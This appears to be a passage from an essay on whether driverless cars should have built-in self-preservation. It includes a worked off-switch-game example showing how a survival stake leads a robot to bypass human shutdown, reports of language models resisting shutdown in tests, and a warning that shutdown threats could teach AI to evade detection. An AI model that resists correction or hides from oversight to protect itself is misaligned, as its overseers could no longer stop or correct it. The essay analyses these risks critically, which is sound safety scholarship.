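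Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found similar limits in a different artificial agent. In a one-step food problem, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it only when the strength of its link to its partner reached about 0.91. In a longer task, linked agents fetched food and carried it to their partners, but they stopped helping when Sanyal turned off the link or shuffled the information about the partner. When staying alive took more energy, the link no longer guaranteed that an agent would rescue its partner. Sanyal makes no claim about empathy or altruism, but if larger machines behaved the same way, those with urgent needs would be least reliable as helpers when they were in trouble themselves.

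A defender can reply that having needs helps an agent understand other agents' needs. In some of the simulations in *Homeostatic Coupling*, an agent learned how its own condition affected its outward expression, then used this to infer its partner's condition from the partner's expression. This worked because both agents expressed hunger in the same way. A car and a pedestrian have very little in common, so even a car that knew everything about dents and flat batteries would have to learn from people what a broken hip is like.

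### Whose survival comes first

A car's survival can conflict with the lives of people outside it. The best-known research on this kind of conflict is about the survival of passengers rather than of the car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of people in the United States. In one, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

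People were much less keen to own such a car. Participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to minimise deaths and 50 for one that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Regulation might not solve the problem, since the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 to 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that such a rule could delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

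The surveys posed imaginary dilemmas in which everybody knew exactly who would die, which real drivers almost never know. But the answers do suggest that buyers will press companies to put passengers before pedestrians. If the car also had an interest in its own survival, that interest would compete with those of both groups, and it's important not to confuse it with the passengers' interests.

Protecting a car often protects its passengers too, since a crash that wrecks the car may well injure them. The two goals diverge when the car is empty, as robotaxis often are between rides. Bonnefon and colleagues didn't ask whether an empty car should hit a wall to save a pedestrian, presumably because hardly anyone would say no. The two goals can also conflict when there are passengers. Engineers design the front of a car to crumple in a crash so that it absorbs energy that would otherwise injure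 people. A car that valued its bodywork for its own sake would have a reason to prefer a stiffer front.

Designers could try to avoid such conflicts by ranking the car's survival last. Isaac Asimov did this in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which allow a robot to protect itself only if this doesn't conflict with protecting people or obeying orders. In his 1942 story "Runaround", however, the ranking is not strict. The makers of an expensive robot have strengthened its self-protection, and someone casually orders it to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the danger and the order balance, while the people who need the selenium are close to dying.

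A strict ranking would prevent this, but the car's survival would then have almost no effect on its decisions. Two paths through traffic hardly ever carry exactly the same risk to people, and any difference in that risk would determine the choice before the car considered its own survival.

Giving a car a real stake could also mean giving up one of the main safety advantages of software. When a Waymo is wrecked, its software keeps running in thousands of other cars, and engineers can use the recordings to improve all of them. For a crash to be a permanent loss in the sense that Christov-Moore and colleagues intend, engineers would have to let each car develop its own skills or memories and keep no copy of them, which safety engineers seem to have little reason to do.

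### What a stake does to the off switch

People also need to be able to stop a car that is making a mistake. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a rational agent would choose to be corrigible.

In their game, a robot is considering an action but isn't certain how good the result would be for the person whose interests it is trying to serve. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off is worth 0.

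Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the robot waits, a well-informed person allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So the robot does better to leave the switch alone, because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If the switch shut the robot down at random half the time, like a power failure, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would have a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot trying to serve a perfectly rational person never does better by bypassing the switch. Bypassing it is strictly worse if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

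We can see what self-preservation would change by adding a loss, s, that the robot itself suffers when it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game has no such loss, and they use s for the act of switching off. Deferring is now worth 6 − 0.4s, because there is a 40% chance that the person will press the switch.

| Cost of being switched off, s | Deferring | Acting at once | Better choice for the robot |
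|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Defer |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | Defer |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 15 | 0 | 2 | Act |

If the person at the switch is perfectly reliable, the robot stops deferring only when s exceeds 10, the harm that the bad action would do. At that point it puts more weight on avoiding shutdown than the person puts on avoiding the harm. This threshold doesn't depend on how sure the robot is that its action is good. A robot that is 99% sure will still wait if s is 9, and one that is only 60% sure won't wait if s is 11.

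People make mistakes, so a smaller stake can be enough to stop the robot from deferring. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Without a stake, deferring is then worth 3, which is still better than acting at once. But the chance that the person presses the switch is now 46%, since some good actions get stopped too. With a stake of s, deferring is worth 3 − 0.46s, and the robot stops deferring once s exceeds about 2.2. A stake of 5, which was harmless in the table, would now make the robot bypass the person.

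Because people make mistakes, a good design has to specify who may stop the car as well as make the car willing to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which certainly shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In the made-up numerical example where the robot has no stake, it should defer as long as the person errs less than 40% of the time, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong. Adults can sometimes fail this test too, as the remote assistant did when telling a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

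Omohundro described an instrumental reason for machines to resist shutdown, but it is weak for a robotaxi if another car can finish the trip. A robotaxi that valued its own survival would still resist. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that some language models have resisted shutdown in constructed tests, though this doesn't show that they have a survival instinct.

Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that an agent with self-preservation might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share priorities with us. But two parties can both value survival and still disagree about whose survival matters more. A vulnerable agent would at least be easier to understand, though it could still be dangerous. Christov-Moore and colleagues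 report no experiment in which vulnerability made an agent easier to switch off.

Fear of shutdown wouldn't be a reliable deterrent either. Crable warns that threatening to shut down an AI system for bad behavior could encourage it to avoid detection. She adds that stopping a large robot or a driverless car may require someone to intervene physically, and that the intervention might come too late.

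### Caution from doubt

The robot in the off-switch game is cautious because it is unsure what people want. Doubt can therefore produce much of the caution that designers might expect from fear, without giving the car a reason to resist correction. At a rolling road block, a car that was unsure whether the police wanted it to pass could slow down, wait and ask.

An agent needs about the right amount of doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is ineffective. In San Francisco, many Waymos that asked for confirmation at dark junctions were ineffective in this way because they waited in the road for answers.

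Uncertainty about what a person wants also doesn't guarantee that a robot will defer to them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people don't always choose what is best for them, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, but this doesn't mean it is sufficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the person's wishes only by waiting. If it had other ways to find out, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide.

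Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, wants to go further and build AI that has no goals of its own. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and answer questions about it. One part would generate theories to explain what the system observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would consider several theories and give each a probability, rather than commit to the most likely one. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea.

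Such a system wouldn't drive a car by itself, because driving means acting to reach a destination. But Bengio wants to use it as a guardrail for systems that do act. The driving software might propose to pass a patrol car on the shoulder, and the guardrail would estimate the probability that this would cause serious harm. If the estimate was 5% and the permitted limit was 0.1%, the guardrail would block the manoeuvre. It would have no stake in whether the car was damaged or the passenger was late.

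Refusing to act is usually safe for a chatbot, but a car at 60 miles per hour can't simply refuse, because stopping in its lane might be worse than what it planned to do. A guardrail for driving would have to compare several dangerous options and recommend one, which would make it more like a driver. It could also miss the same things as the driving software. For example, if none of its theories included the possibility that the police were clearing the road ahead, it would underestimate the danger of passing. The strange failures of robotaxis more often involve a poor understanding of the situation than the goals that Bengio's proposal addresses.

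### Leaving the stakes with people

The company behind a driverless car can lose a great deal in a crash, even though the car's software has nothing at stake. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. The company's chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

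British law is designed to create such stakes. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised driverless vehicle must have an organisation that is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine that organisation or suspend the authorisation, and withholding safety information is a crime. Under an earlier law, insurers pay people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Insurers therefore have a reason to find out which cars are dangerous and charge more to insure them.

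This arrangement avoids the trouble with s. A company that loses money when an unsafe car hurts somebody has a reason to keep the off switch working, and the car still has no reason to protect itself from the company.

But a financial stake gives good incentives only if the company pays for the harm. Suppose a software fault will injure two people before the next planned update, doing $1 million of harm to each, and an urgent repair would cost $1.5 million. A company that expects to pay the full $2 million saves money by making the repair. If only half of such claims succeed, it expects to pay $1 million and saves money by waiting. Koopman and Widen's proposal to judge a "computer driver" by the standard of a careful human would make claims easier to win and so strengthen the company's incentive. A company's financial interests can also work against safety, as they may have done when Waymo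 refused the Austin school district's request.

A company's stake also can't supply judgement in the moment. Its managers may dread a lawsuit, but their fear can affect what happens at a road block only through software they approved earlier or staff who answer the car's request for help. If the software doesn't detect anything unusual, nobody with a stake gets to decide. The company does have a reason to find out afterwards why the software failed and correct it, which fear in the car wouldn't necessarily achieve.

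### Whether the machine could be wronged

The objections to built-in self-preservation so far have been about people's safety, but there is also a moral objection on behalf of the machine. If a car really felt fear or pain, we might wrong it by sending it into danger, or by building it to have those feelings.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2021 for a ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, and is in states that it experiences as bad. It must also be unable to recognise that its self-model is only a model, so that it experiences those states as its own. People who want to give machines felt concern would be deliberately trying to create most of these conditions.

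Metzinger worries mainly about scale, because a program that suffers can be copied. If the software in each of Waymo's 4,488 cars felt afraid for one minute a day, that would add up to about 75 hours of fear every day. Training could be much worse. Schmalzried wants his car to learn by crashing in simulation as often as possible, which is a sensible way to collect data if the software can't suffer, but would be very cruel if each crash frightened it.

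The obvious reply is that a regulated variable is not a feeling. A thermostat isn't uncomfortable in a cold room, and rewarding a program for recharging a battery doesn't make a low battery painful. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering tests this reply against a standard training exercise in which a program controls a cart with a pole balanced on it. The program scores 0 while the pole is nearly upright, −1 at each step when the pole leans, and −1,000 if the pole falls. The essay first describes this as a scientist repeatedly punishing a small creature for letting a pole tip, which would be outrageous if the creature were an animal.

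The essay gives two reasons why the program's position is different. First, learning from reward is distinct from liking it. Changes to dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward learning, alter how hard animals work for a reward but often leave their signs of pleasure unchanged. Second, people learn a good deal without being conscious of it. The essay still concludes that such programs matter slightly, and that enormous numbers of them might matter a lot. The first part of that conclusion is hard to test, and somebody who thinks the program feels nothing will conclude that even enormous numbers of them don't matter.

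Recent work has made the reply less decisive by questioning whether welfare requires feeling. In a 2025 article, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents built on language models may have wellbeing even if they aren't conscious. On one common theory, an individual's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such agents may have desires. A robotaxi with an interest in surviving would be a stronger candidate for wellbeing than today's robotaxis. Most people will probably find it hard to believe that an unconscious car can be badly off, and may take this as a reason to doubt the theory.

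The dispute has also reached a wider public. A May 2026 talk, *Machine Consciousness and Moral Vertigo*, contrasts Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical on AI denies that AI has moral standing, with the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who wants to keep the possibility open. The talk also discusses what it means to harm something that people can copy, pause or restore. If a car is wrecked and its software resumes from a copy, it is unclear whether anyone has lost anything, because ordinary ideas about killing and injury were made for creatures that exist only once.

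Defenders of built-in stakes must therefore choose between regulated variables and felt concern, and both have drawbacks. A regulated variable raises little moral difficulty, but it seems to do nothing for driving that an ordinary penalty couldn't do. Felt concern might do more, though nobody has shown that it would, and it is the kind of stake most likely to create a machine that can suffer. Man and Damasio predicted that their machines would have equivalents of feelings. If "equivalent" means only that the variables function like feelings, the moral worry mostly disappears, but so does much of the reason to expect better judgement from these machines than from a cost function.

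If a car had moral status, deciding whether to switch it off would also be harder. Bengio and Eric Elmoznino warned in *Science* in 2025 that people who come to believe AI systems are conscious may give them rights that make them difficult to shut down. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued the same year that many safety measures, such as confining or altering AI systems, would need moral justification if those systems had interests. Suppose a car is about to do something that would cause people 5 units of harm, and switching it off would cause the car 8. The person at the switch ought to let the car continue if its losses count as much as ours, but faces no such dilemma if it has no interests.
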